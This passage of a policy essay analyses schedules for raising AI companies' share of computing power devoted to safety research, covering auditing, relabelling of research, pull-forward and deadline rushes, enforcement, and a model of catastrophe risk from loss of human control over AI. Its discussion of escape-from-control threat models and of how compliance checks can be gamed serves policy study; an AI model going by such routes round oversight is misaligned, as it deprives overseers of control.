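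Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. According to Lifland, this involves confirming that the computing power the auditor can see goes where the company claims, and that none is hidden elsewhere. Hiding computing power can raise the reported safety share by shrinking the reported total. Suppose a company uses 100 units for research, of which 10 go to safety. If it moves 50 units of capabilities research to an outside firm and leaves them out of its report, the reported safety share doubles from 10% to 20%. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, including rented chips. A large gap between its estimate and a company's reported total would at least be a reason to ask questions.

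Accounting rules can also discourage useful work, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that standards avoid this. For example, a company might devote 10 of its 100 units of computing to safety research and then add 20 units to monitor its AI agents. If the monitoring counts toward the total but not toward safety, the safety share falls from 10% to about 8%, which gives the company a reason not to monitor. Measuring the share against research computing alone would remove this penalty, as long as monitoring did not count as research.

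Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure would hold up in a real slowdown, when companies would have much more to gain by cheating. They estimate that with additional measures auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. The effect on a schedule depends on whether this means six percentage points of all computing power or 6% of the reported figure. Six percentage points would be more than the whole 4% for other research in their example. An auditor could not then confirm that a company had met a 5% minimum, although a reported 25% would mean at least 19%. If the error were 6% of the reported figure, a reported 25% would mean at least 23.5%. Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any given detail, so a schedule would be safer with a few large steps than with many small ones that an auditor may be unable to tell apart.

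### Relabelling

Even a perfect count of chip hours would not show what the research was for. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty separating safety from capabilities research, because companies know more about their own work and most research will probably mix the two. For example, Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as a stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless. A log could record the stage's total chip hours, but it would be hard to say how many were for safety.

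Automated research makes this harder. In an Anthropic experiment described by IFP, AI models working on an open problem in AI safety improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. A company could reasonably want better models for this kind of work, but a model that is better at proposing and testing ideas about safety is probably better at doing the same for capabilities. OpenAI's planned automated alignment researcher would have raised the same problem if anyone had audited the 20% pledge.

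A company can therefore meet a schedule on paper by changing what it calls its research. Suppose that 6 of its 100 units of research computing clearly go to safety, 14 go to mixed work and 80 clearly go to capabilities. Its safety share depends on how it classifies the mixed work:

| Rule | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Mixed work counts as safety | 20% |
| Half of the mixed work counts as safety | 13% |
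| Mixed work counts as capabilities | 6% |
| All work counts as capabilities | 0% |

If the company had to reach a 20% safety share by July 2027, it could get there from 6% by relabeling capabilities work as safety work, without reallocating any chips. Dean and Larsen list this kind of misclassification among the problems that can arise without explicit deception. Researchers who know that safety projects get chips more easily may start describing their projects that way, and managers with a date to meet have little reason to object.

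A schedule should therefore fix the classification rule as firmly as the percentage. The company could publish several disclosures before the first date, so that outsiders knew the starting level. If it later changed the rule, the auditor could use the old logs to recalculate the earlier figures, which would show how much of an increase came from the new rule. The recalculation would not show whether the original rule was any good.

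### A broad definition of capabilities research

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities research. They consider it much worse to miss real capabilities research than to include some harmless work by mistake. They want a definition that ensures limits on capabilities work slow AI progress, even if companies redescribe or adjust their activities to avoid those limits. They also want it to be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply it. Dean and Larsen similarly count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

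The simplest definition that meets these aims would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can still use the rest of their computing power to improve safety. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest that narrow safety work, narrow product development or both could also count as capabilities work. Counting safety work this way would be strict but workable under a ceiling on capabilities research, but it would make no sense under a schedule for the safety share, because the share would be zero however much safety work the company did.

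The broad definition can discourage useful mixed research. The company in the table would need another 14 units of clearly separate safety work to reach 20%, and it might take them from its mixed projects. Those projects might include its most valuable safety research, such as attempts to make its newest models more honest during training. The shift would raise the company's safety share but might make its models less safe.

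Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. This makes the auditor's work easier, but much safety research uses little computing power. A company that must raise safety's share of computing power therefore has a reason to prefer safety projects that use a lot of it.

### Publishing the work

The AI Futures Project relies on publication instead. A company gains little from capabilities research that its competitors can read, so the auditor would mostly check whether the company had published the work, which is easier than deciding what the work was for. Publication also lets outside researchers use the results and point out projects that plainly have nothing to do with safety.

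Requiring companies to publish all code and every intermediate result would make some of the research less useful, because they might keep their newest production code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them. Safety teams would then be studying systems unlike the ones the company was building. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's architecture, but not for progress in capabilities. Each exception makes the experiments more realistic but the company's claims harder to check.

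One drawback of publishing progress in capabilities is that all companies may move faster, including those in countries without a schedule, even though none gains much advantage over its competitors. The AI Futures Project is more willing to make all AI research public under an international agreement than in the United States alone, though it says this depends partly on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

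Some safety research is dangerous to publish for a different reason. For example, Anthropic has a new method for finding ways around its own safeguards, which stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. This is safety research by almost any definition, but releasing the code and results could help the people the safeguards are supposed to stop. Such research would need an exception, and auditors would have to make sure that companies did not stretch the exception to cover ordinary trade secrets.

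The AI Futures Project considers another approach about as good as publication. Auditors would confirm privately that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its leading models. The government would then adjust the minimum to allow for this gain. The company could keep its secrets and run experiments on its newest systems, but the auditors would again have to judge what the research was for.

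## How companies can act around a known date

Companies will know the date at least a year in advance. Even if auditors classify the work accurately, a company can do capabilities research before the date, fill the quota at the last minute with whatever safety work is at hand, or press for a later date.

### Doing the work early

Pull-forward means doing restricted work before a known date to escape a rule. Economists have studied it among buyers of diesel trucks. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightens its pollution limits for new trucks, the cleaner models cost more, so a haulage firm that will soon need trucks can save money by buying them just before the new limits take effect.

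Lam and Bausell (2007), in *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation*, found that manufacturers built 20% to 23% more heavy trucks than usual in the six months before new EPA standards took effect. The EPA had brought the standards forward from 2004 to 2002. The estimate is based on US and Canadian production figures for 1992 through 2003 and allows for the state of the economy, prices and the season. The study did not estimate what happened after the standards took effect, so it does not show whether buyers wanted extra trucks or the same trucks sooner.

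Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, studied truck sales before and after the EPA's 2007 emission standards took effect. The standards cut permitted soot by 90% and nitrogen oxides by about 92%. The EPA expected them to add $3,230 to the price of a truck in the early years, while manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. The researchers predicted monthly US sales of the largest trucks from the oil price, economic output, the year and the month, then compared actual sales with those predictions. Sales averaged about 14,400 trucks a month. In the seven months before July 2007, which they take as the start of the rule, firms bought about 4,000 to 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted. In the seven months afterwards, they bought about 4,700 to 5,200 fewer a month than predicted. The rise and the fall were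 not statistically different in size, so firms seem to have bought trucks earlier without buying more overall.

I would not lean on the exact numbers.

In *2007 Truck Market*, a trade magazine article from March 2007, Smith and Lockridge (2007) place the rush in 2006 and cite analysts' estimate of about 55,000 trucks. If that is right, much of the early buying was over before the economists' seven-month window opened. The economists' model also gives each calendar year its own average, so a rush that lasted most of 2006 would look like an ordinary good year. In both accounts, though, many firms bought early.

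Firms do not always pull purchases forward before a new standard. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no effect as strong as that of 2007 around the standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010, which is in some tension with Lam and Bausell's result for 2002. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest that the 2007 standards stood out because they cost the most and required technology that trucking firms did not know or trust. They expected no rush before later greenhouse gas standards, because buyers would recover the cost through fuel savings. By the same reasoning, an AI company has most to gain from pull-forward when a step is large and its cost is hard to predict, as with a jump from 5% to 25%, and less to gain if the required safety work also improves its products.

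An AI company can also hold safety work back. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research computing a quarter and, without a schedule, would give 15 of them to safety in each of two quarters. If a schedule requires 10% in the first quarter and 20% in the second, the company can delay some safety projects and use 10 units for safety in the first quarter and 20 in the second. Its safety share doubles and it meets both requirements, but it does the same 30 units of safety work as it would have without the schedule, some of it later.

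It is harder to pull forward large amounts of AI research than truck purchases. Truck makers could build more when orders rose, but an AI company that wants extra computing power at short notice may have to take it from customers or from its safety teams. Researchers also cannot run an experiment before they have the results it depends on. However, the company keeps any gains it makes early, because a model that finishes training in December is just as capable in January.

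Companies can also stockpile training data before a known date. The AI Futures Project warns that under a temporary pause on training, companies might "frontload data generation for later usage". They could have their models produce huge numbers of worked problems before the pause and train new models on them afterwards. The group also proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, since an outside firm could otherwise generate the data for them. Those two commitments do not cover data that a company generated for itself before the scheduled date. An auditor could record the stockpile on that date and count any later use of it as capabilities research, measured by the computing power it took to produce.

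Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend phasing standards in or giving credit for early compliance to prevent a rush. If the safety share jumps from 20% to 40% on January 1, a company can avoid the whole increase by moving work from January back to December. If the share instead rises by a little over three points a month, moving work one month earlier avoids only that month's rise. Credit for early safety work would remove the reason to hold projects back, but it should be measured in units of computing power rather than percentage points. A company that did ten extra units of safety work with a 100-unit fleet would bank 10 percentage points, which it could use to skip 20 units of work after the fleet doubled.

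A base period in the past also makes a rule harder to game when the rule refers to a company's earlier level. If a company must cut capabilities research by 20% from its level just before the date, it can first raise that research from 60 units to 75, and the cut will only bring it back to 60. If the rule instead refers to a quarter that ended before anyone proposed it, the company must go down to 48. However, companies may not have kept good enough records of that quarter, and the figure soon becomes outdated in a fleet that doubles every year.

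### Filling the quota in a hurry

A company that has not prepared by January 1 suddenly has to do a great deal of safety research and may not have enough worthwhile projects. The closest evidence on how such a rush affects quality comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from drug makers in exchange for faster decisions. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs.

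Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, including 97 approved in the last two months before a deadline. About 14% of those 97 later left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 3% of the other drugs. KFF Health News reported the results in March 2008 in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

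The FDA replied that its own records of approval times differed from Carpenter's. Its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Carpenter granted that nobody could blame a deadline for any single case. In July he admitted missing four or five black box warnings, though he said the FDA had missed some too. His corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, were 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others, which narrowed the gap from more than fourfold to threefold.

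Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used a longer run of data and again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that with cleaner data and controls for other plausible causes, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, but the objection is reasonable. Difficult applications probably take longer to review, so they would be more likely both to reach the deadline and to have safety problems under any timetable.

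Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this difficulty. They found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, though no formal quota explains the pattern. Drugs approved in these surges had more serious side effects, including more deaths. There is no obvious reason for difficult drugs to come up for approval at these times, so this is better evidence that the hurry itself does harm.

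Safety research could suffer in the same way. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone notices a missed deadline at once, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. An auditor can likewise see at the end of a quarter whether a company reached 20%, long before anyone knows whether the research was any good. A quarterly average also allows a company to leave safety at 10% for two months and raise it to 40% in the third. The easiest way to do that is to run a few very large experiments, even if its researchers would have chosen different ones.

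An FDA deadline is only partly comparable to a safety schedule, because the deadline limits the time for each decision, while the schedule requires a quantity of work and lets each project take as long as it needs. Much of the harm from hurried research would be wasted chips, but a rushed test would be more dangerous if it missed a fault in a model and led the company to release that model.

Averaging the safety share over the previous three months, recalculated every two weeks, would make a last-minute surge less useful. Letting a company carry a small shortfall into the next quarter would give researchers time to design better experiments. Carpenter advised Congress to rely less on deadlines and more on hiring staff, and an AI company could use the year before an increase to build up its safety teams. The FDA also authorized its managers to miss a deadline when necessary. That protects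 quality, but a company under a safety schedule would often judge a delay necessary.

### Why a sincere promise slips

A company can fully intend to raise its safety share and still prefer to wait when the date comes. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the standard account is Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government tries to discourage people from building houses on a flood plain by saying it will not protect them from floods. People build anyway because they know the government will want to protect the houses once they are there.

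In an invented example, a company announces in 2027 that it will raise its safety share to 40% in 2028. The announcement is worth 10 to the company in 2027, because worried employees stay and legislators hold off on stricter rules. By raising the share in 2028, the company will lose 8, with 2 in direct costs and 6 from falling behind rivals that do not follow. It will also gain 5 from the safety work. Making and keeping the promise is therefore worth 10 + 5 − 8 = 7, compared with 0 for never promising.

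By January 2028 the company has already received the 10 for its promise. Raising the share now would yield 5 − 8 = −3 and postponing would yield 0, so it postpones, even though everything has gone as it expected. If employees and legislators had foreseen this in 2027, they would have given the company nothing for the promise, and it would have ended up with 0 instead of 7. The company would therefore have gained from a way to bind its later managers.

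In this example, any penalty above 3 would be enough. But if automated research made a lead over rivals twice as valuable by 2028, the loss from falling behind would be 12 instead of 6, and the penalty would have to exceed 9. A fixed dollar fine set years ahead could easily be too small. A fine proportional to the company's spending on computing would be more likely to stay large enough.

### What could hold a company to the date

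Law is the most obvious source of a penalty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, Congress can suggest a nonbinding time frame for an agency to act, set a hard deadline, or add penalties for missing one. People affected by a delay can sue, but only over a specific action that the law requires. If Congress has left the decision to the agency, the courts will dismiss the case.

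These rules bind agencies, not companies, but a safety schedule in law would probably need to bind both. A regulator would have to define safety research before companies could comply, and if the regulator was late, companies would have a good excuse for being late too. The distinction between required and discretionary action also matters for the drafting, because a court could enforce "20% of research computing, averaged over each quarter" far more easily than "a substantial fraction". Legislators can still change the dates, as they have for pollution and AI rules, but they usually have to do so in public.

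A company could sign a contract promising an outside safety nonprofit a stated amount of computing power from a stated date. The nonprofit would then have a reason to insist on the date, and could sue if the computing power did not arrive. But the two sides can also agree to change the contract, and a nonprofit that hopes for more computing power next year may not want to fight over this year's. The company could make the promise firmer by paying for the computing power in advance.

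Outside auditors make it harder for a company to miss a date quietly, as OpenAI could with its 20% pledge, and a law or contract can attach consequences to what they find. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company uses its computing power, though it would prefer auditors as well. Regularly published figures also show trouble early. If a company is still at 12% in October, with 40% due in January, outsiders can ask for an explanation while there is still time to act.

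A shared date deals with the largest cost in the example, the ground lost to rivals. The table gives the value to one company in 2028, assuming that it would gain 6 by pulling ahead of rivals that raised their shares:

| | Rivals raise their shares | Rivals postpone |
|---|---|---|
| The company raises its share | 3 | −3 |
| The company postpones | 6 | 0 |

The companies all do better if they all raise their shares than if none do, but each does better by postponing, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared date does not remove it. The companies can still keep to the date if each expects that the rest would soon postpone too if it did, so that it would gain 6 once and then lose 3 in every later period. This requires rivals to find out quickly when a company postpones. The AI Futures Project sees some hope for such agreements about levels of risk, but calls them very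 fragile, because one defection could send every company back to racing. It also worries that international agreements would leave a lot of computing power outside capabilities research, ready to speed up AI development as soon as an agreement collapsed.

### The White House dates

Six companies now have a shared set of deadlines, though no deadline concerns the safety share. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an AI accord with the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord contained four commitments and no dates. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By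 January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.

The wording gets softer towards the end of the list. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31. The accord is also nonbinding, according to a Semafor report excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). As of December 6, neither date had arrived, so it was too early to say whether the companies would meet them.

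The dates do put some pressure on the companies, because all six share them and outsiders should be able to tell on January 1 which companies have hired an auditor. If only one company had failed to hire one, it would look bad and annoy an administration it has good reason to keep friendly. But if several missed the date together, each would have much less to fear.

Hiring an auditor also doesn't ensure a timely audit, since, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. With only four weeks' notice, a company might hire whichever firm is available and put off the difficult question of access. Anthropic's redactions from METR's October assessment show how much that question matters. Companies have even more freedom with the roadmaps due on December 31, since each sets its own timeline and can schedule its most expensive controls last.

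## What it costs to raise the share too early or too late

A company can also keep to its schedule exactly and still raise the share at the wrong time. The right time depends on the danger point, the unknown moment by which the company needs the higher safety share. A schedule fires early if it raises the share before the danger point, and late if it raises it afterwards. The danger point comes before the dangerous system is ready, because research takes time to produce anything useful. Suppose a system able to escape human control will be ready in January 2028, and making it safe takes nine months of work at a 40% share. The danger point is then April 2027, and a schedule that reaches 40% in January 2028 fires nine months late.

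### The costs of early firing

If a company raises the safety share early, weaker AI systems do the extra safety work. In August 2026 Claude did none of Anthropic's research fully on its own, so a company that raised its safety share that month would mostly have given chips to projects that people still had to supervise. The same chips might have supported much better research a year later. Nobody has measured how much better that research would be, and much of the disagreement about timing depends on the answer.

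Raising safety's share also takes computing power away from other uses. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, going from 5% to 25% of all computing power would divert computing worth nearly $8 billion a year. If it comes from customers, they get less service. Taking it from capabilities research would delay better models and their benefits, which IFP says include faster economic growth and new cures.

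A company that slows its capabilities research may also lose its lead over rivals. A rule that binds all American companies mostly prevents them from losing ground to each other, but it doesn't bind China. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. The United States could therefore slow down for about a year before losing its lead, and any months it used before the danger point would not be available then. But if China can steal the best American models anyway, racing ahead gains little, and slowing down while improving security might even lengthen the lead.

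Raising the share too early may also wear out political support. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes the consensus in Washington and San Francisco for slowing AI as "fragile" and says it changes by the week. If companies gave a quarter of their computing power to safety for two years and nothing went wrong, opponents would call the rule unnecessary, even if the safety work had prevented the harm. If a legislature then repealed the rule just before the danger point, the schedule would have the drawbacks of raising the share both too early and too late.

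### The costs of late firing

A company that raises the share too late builds its most dangerous systems with little safety work behind them. It can respond by putting thousands of AI researchers on the problem, but some of the work has to happen in order. For example, a line of research might take five rounds of two-month experiments, or ten months in total, with each round depending on the results of the one before. A company with six months left can finish only three rounds. Doubling its chips would let it run more experiments in each round, but it still wouldn't have time for a fourth.

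The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls this serial depth. He compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one story before they start the next. He was less certain of this consideration than of any other in the essay, partly because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. A couple of years mattered little when he expected decades of warning, but it matters a great deal if the whole period of automated research lasts only a year or two.

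### Which losses a company can recover

Raising the share too early deprives customers of service that they never get back, but the loss stops growing once the company lowers the share again. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. She also thinks that people would restart AI development if they had stopped it by mistake, because they would not forget about something so valuable. She compares the fear of a permanent stop to a person on fire objecting to being doused for fear of never getting warm again.

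Others think that lost momentum is hard to regain. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that much recent progress depends on a surge of investment, and that a pause would probably scare investors away and cause a long slump. Leicht also calls it a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position.

These arguments against a pause apply less to a higher safety share. The company can keep its staff and keep running its chips, and it can serve as many customers as before if it takes the computing power from capabilities research. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which training resumes if other companies don't follow, and staff move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. A company that raised its safety share in this way could move the same people and chips back within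 months. The lead it gave up would be harder to recover, particularly if a rival had used the time well.

A company that raises the safety share too late can't go back and start the research sooner. If it has lost control of an AI system by then, it may not be able to do anything. This is a good reason to raise the share somewhat early, but a schedule that starts ten years ahead could use up the company's lead and political support long before they were needed.

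### Gan's model

Gan quantifies part of this problem by modeling one company through a dangerous period, which begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company starts from the familiar split of 50% for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and doubles its fleet every six months. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

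Capabilities research moves faster with more computing power, but less than proportionally. If the company halves its research share, capabilities research slows to about 71% of its previous pace, and the period lasts about four months longer. Better models also speed up the research, making it ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start with the same computing power.

Safety research builds up knowledge. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated computing power, for instance by studying models already in use, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

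knowledge gained per month ∝ ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore raises learning by only about a fifth. The danger in any month has two parts. One comes from spending time with AI of a given capability, and the other from training something more capable. Knowledge shrinks both:

monthly danger = (danger from time at this level + danger from moving up) × e^(−knowledge)

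With Gan's baseline numbers, eight months of learning at a 5% share halve the danger that AI of any given capability poses.

The learning formula can also be used to work out what a late start costs. Suppose a company needs as much knowledge as twelve months at a 20% share would give it, but spends the first few months at 5%:

| Months at 5% before the increase | Share needed for the rest of the year |
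|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 6 | 45% |
| 9 | 125% |

A company that raises the safety share three months late can make up the missed safety research with fairly little extra computing power, but if it is nine months late, it would need more computing power than it has.

### Who pays, and when

Gan's regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have received during the period (about two months' worth), and no new capability level may arrive more than twelve months late.

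Whether the company should take computing power for safety work from customers or from capabilities research depends on how much customers can use once that research ends. Each percentage point taken from research delays its end by about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge longer to build up, so a point taken from research reduces the danger 25% more than a point taken from customers. Even so, in the baseline it is better to take from customers if they will be able to use more than 63.5% of the fleet afterwards. Below that level, some should come from research.

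This threshold depends on how much computing power capabilities research uses at the start. If it uses more than 64% instead of 50%, taking from research is better no matter how much customers could use later. Anthropic's share prospectus implies that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so it doesn't establish that capabilities research exceeds 64%, but Gan reads it as favoring cuts to capabilities research.

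When safety work is increased by reducing service to customers, the increase should come early. Early knowledge protects for longer, and customers lose less because the fleet is still small and the models they give up are less useful. The table shows what different timings achieve. All the increases reduce service to customers by the same amount, and none of them delays capabilities.

| Safety share during the period | Chance of catastrophe |
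|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8%, later 5% | 52% |
| Twelve steps, starting above a third and falling to 5% | 51% |

Better timing alone lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost seven percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-step plan lowers it to 14%. In either case, plans that can also cut capabilities research lower it by less than one further point. Tripling the limit on customers' losses lowers the 51% to 36%.

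On Gan's full-speed path, even month twelve of 18 is early. The two-stage plan cuts the safety share back to 5% at about that point, when AI has covered 30% of the distance between the two milestones. AI covers the second half of the distance in the last three months, and those months carry three quarters of the danger. The plan therefore spends about a year building up knowledge before a short and very dangerous stretch.

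In Gan's model, the safety share should be highest when the dangerous period begins and fall from there. A schedule that rises from 10% to 20% to 40% fits the model only if it reaches 40% before AI automates coding. If the dangerous period began in July 2027, this hypothetical schedule would require 20% for the first six months, when safety work takes the fewest resources, and 40% after that.

### Committing before the technology is known

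Gan's finding that committing early loses little comes from a test of 13 cases, which differ in, for example, how productive safety research is and how well its findings carry over to stronger models. He looked for a single constant division of computing power that would be close to the best one in every case. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, that division came within 0.15 percentage points of the best at the 11.5% limit.

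The regulator gives up little by committing to a plan, partly because it knows in advance how much customers will lose. That loss does not depend on how well the safety research goes, and the best way to use the allowance was almost the same in all ten cases. But a committed plan can still leave the risk very high. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from about 98% to 97%, and the regulator has no regrets only because no other constant plan within the limits does better.

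The exception is safety work that also advances capabilities, where committing in advance can lose up to 5.9 points. The committed plan is hardly more dangerous in this case, at 58.7% instead of 58.1%. But the safety work brings customers better models sooner, partly making up for the service they lose. A regulator who had known this could have required more safety work for the same net loss to customers, lowering the risk to about 53%. The 5.9 points are mostly this missed reduction in risk, and a government could recover some of it by raising the share once it saw the effect.

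None of this shows what a company would lose by choosing the wrong date, because all 13 cases begin when AI automates coding. Gan's regulator may not know how safety research works, but it always knows that the dangerous period has started. A company choosing a calendar date does not know whether that period will have started by then.

### The assumptions behind the result

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also guessed that careful regulation could lower the risk to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a twelve-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore follows from the guess and isn't evidence for it. The twelve-step plan would leave the risk at 58% if the pause lowered it only to 50%, and at 43% if the pause lowered it to 30%.

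The case for starting early depends more on two other assumptions. In the baseline, a given share of computing power produces as much safety knowledge in the first month as in the last, although the fleet has grown eightfold by then. Early work therefore uses far fewer chips for the same result. If the output of safety research instead grew with the square root of the fleet's size, this part of the advantage would disappear, but early knowledge would still protect against more of the later danger.

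Gan also assumes that stronger AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast but does not make safety research more productive. This is hard to reconcile with the companies' plan, which relies on AI to speed up safety research. According to Gan, safety research productivity would have to rise more than about threefold over the period before it could become better to shift safety work later relative to serving customers, and even that might not be enough. A tenfold rise, like the one he assumes for capabilities research, would be well above this minimum.

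### Early safety work and early slowing

The AI Futures Project assumes the opposite, that smarter AI systems will help more with alignment. Its objection to a constant percentage, that most of the extra time comes while AI is still weak, rests partly on this assumption. Slowing down before AI automates coding mostly delays that milestone and adds less time to the dangerous period afterwards.

The two positions are partly compatible, because the group is discussing a slowdown in capabilities research and the plans in Gan's table don't slow it at all. A company could start its safety work early by reducing service to customers, and slow capabilities research later. The positions conflict when the allowed loss of service is large enough that capabilities research should be cut too. Gan's best plans then make the deepest cuts at the start of the dangerous period, since an early delay gives knowledge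 more time to build up before every later level. Those cuts come too soon if stronger AI makes safety research much more productive.

Slowing early has other advantages that neither argument includes. The AI Futures Project thinks it would set a precedent for slowing later and teach governments and companies how to do it competently. In August its members disagreed about whether aggressive slowing should begin at once. Some thought it clearly good, and others neutral or only slightly good. By December the group had become more impatient. Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious.

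Dean and Larsen estimate that a strict cap on capabilities research of 15% of computing power, starting as early as January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a burst of rapid progress as AI systems improve their successors) by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to negotiate something more durable. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States can gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, so the cap might use up nearly all the time available if China did not join in. Small measures gain much less time. Lifland's group calculates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

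A cap on capabilities research does not guarantee much more safety research. In Dean and Larsen's invented example of a looser cap, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of computing power. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to the programs that screen for misuse, and 7 to research that does little for capabilities. The company would have more time before the danger point, but it would still need a separate minimum for safety to make sure it used that time.

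### Early work that keeps its value

The amount of effort wasted by raising the share too early also depends on what the safety teams do. Ord points out that people see distant problems poorly, so someone who works on a specific risk years in advance may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or may do slowly what later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that such work was worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later.

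Other work is worth more the earlier it happens. Ord's examples include finding out whether the effort is heading in the right direction, improving the skills of people and organizations, and attracting more people and money. He thought using labor in these ways could plausibly produce ten times as much value. Specific research can also be worth doing early if it shows which problems are real or persuades other researchers to take them seriously.

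These are guesses, and Ord made them when a survey of experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. With only a few years to go, researchers can see the problems more clearly, so research on specific problems loses less by being done early. Recruiting and training also have less time to produce results. Starting a safety researcher's two-year training in 2027 is worthwhile if the danger point is in 2032, but nearly useless if it is in 2028.

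Ord's argument supports starting a schedule with work that will still be useful if the date turns out to be wrong. A company could build tools that let AI systems run safety experiments, and find out how far it can trust the results. It could also train its safety staff and give auditors practice with its records. Fixing faults specific to a model it will replace in six months is a poorer use of the time, unless the company learns something about the next model by doing so.

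A schedule that counts only computing power gives companies little reason to train people and prepare auditors, because that work uses almost no chips. A company could fill a 10% quota in January 2027 with large experiments on its current models and reach the next step with no more trained staff than before. The first step might therefore work better with a modest share of computing power and a separate requirement for staff and auditors.

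## Choosing a date when timelines are uncertain

Whatever the first step contains, it needs a date. Nobody publishes forecasts of the danger point, which depends on how long safety research takes as well as on how fast AI improves. Several people do forecast milestones close to it, and in the autumn of 2026 some of them brought their predicted dates forward by years.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

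*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives separate forecasts for Automated Coder, the full automation of software engineering. The 10th percentile is the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of having arrived, in the forecaster's view.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
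| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three work on the AI Futures Project's forecasts and use the same model, but their medians are 26 months apart. One of their simpler methods shows how this can happen. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift was 2 in August, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that Automated Coder arrives at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and puts Automated Coder in May 2028.

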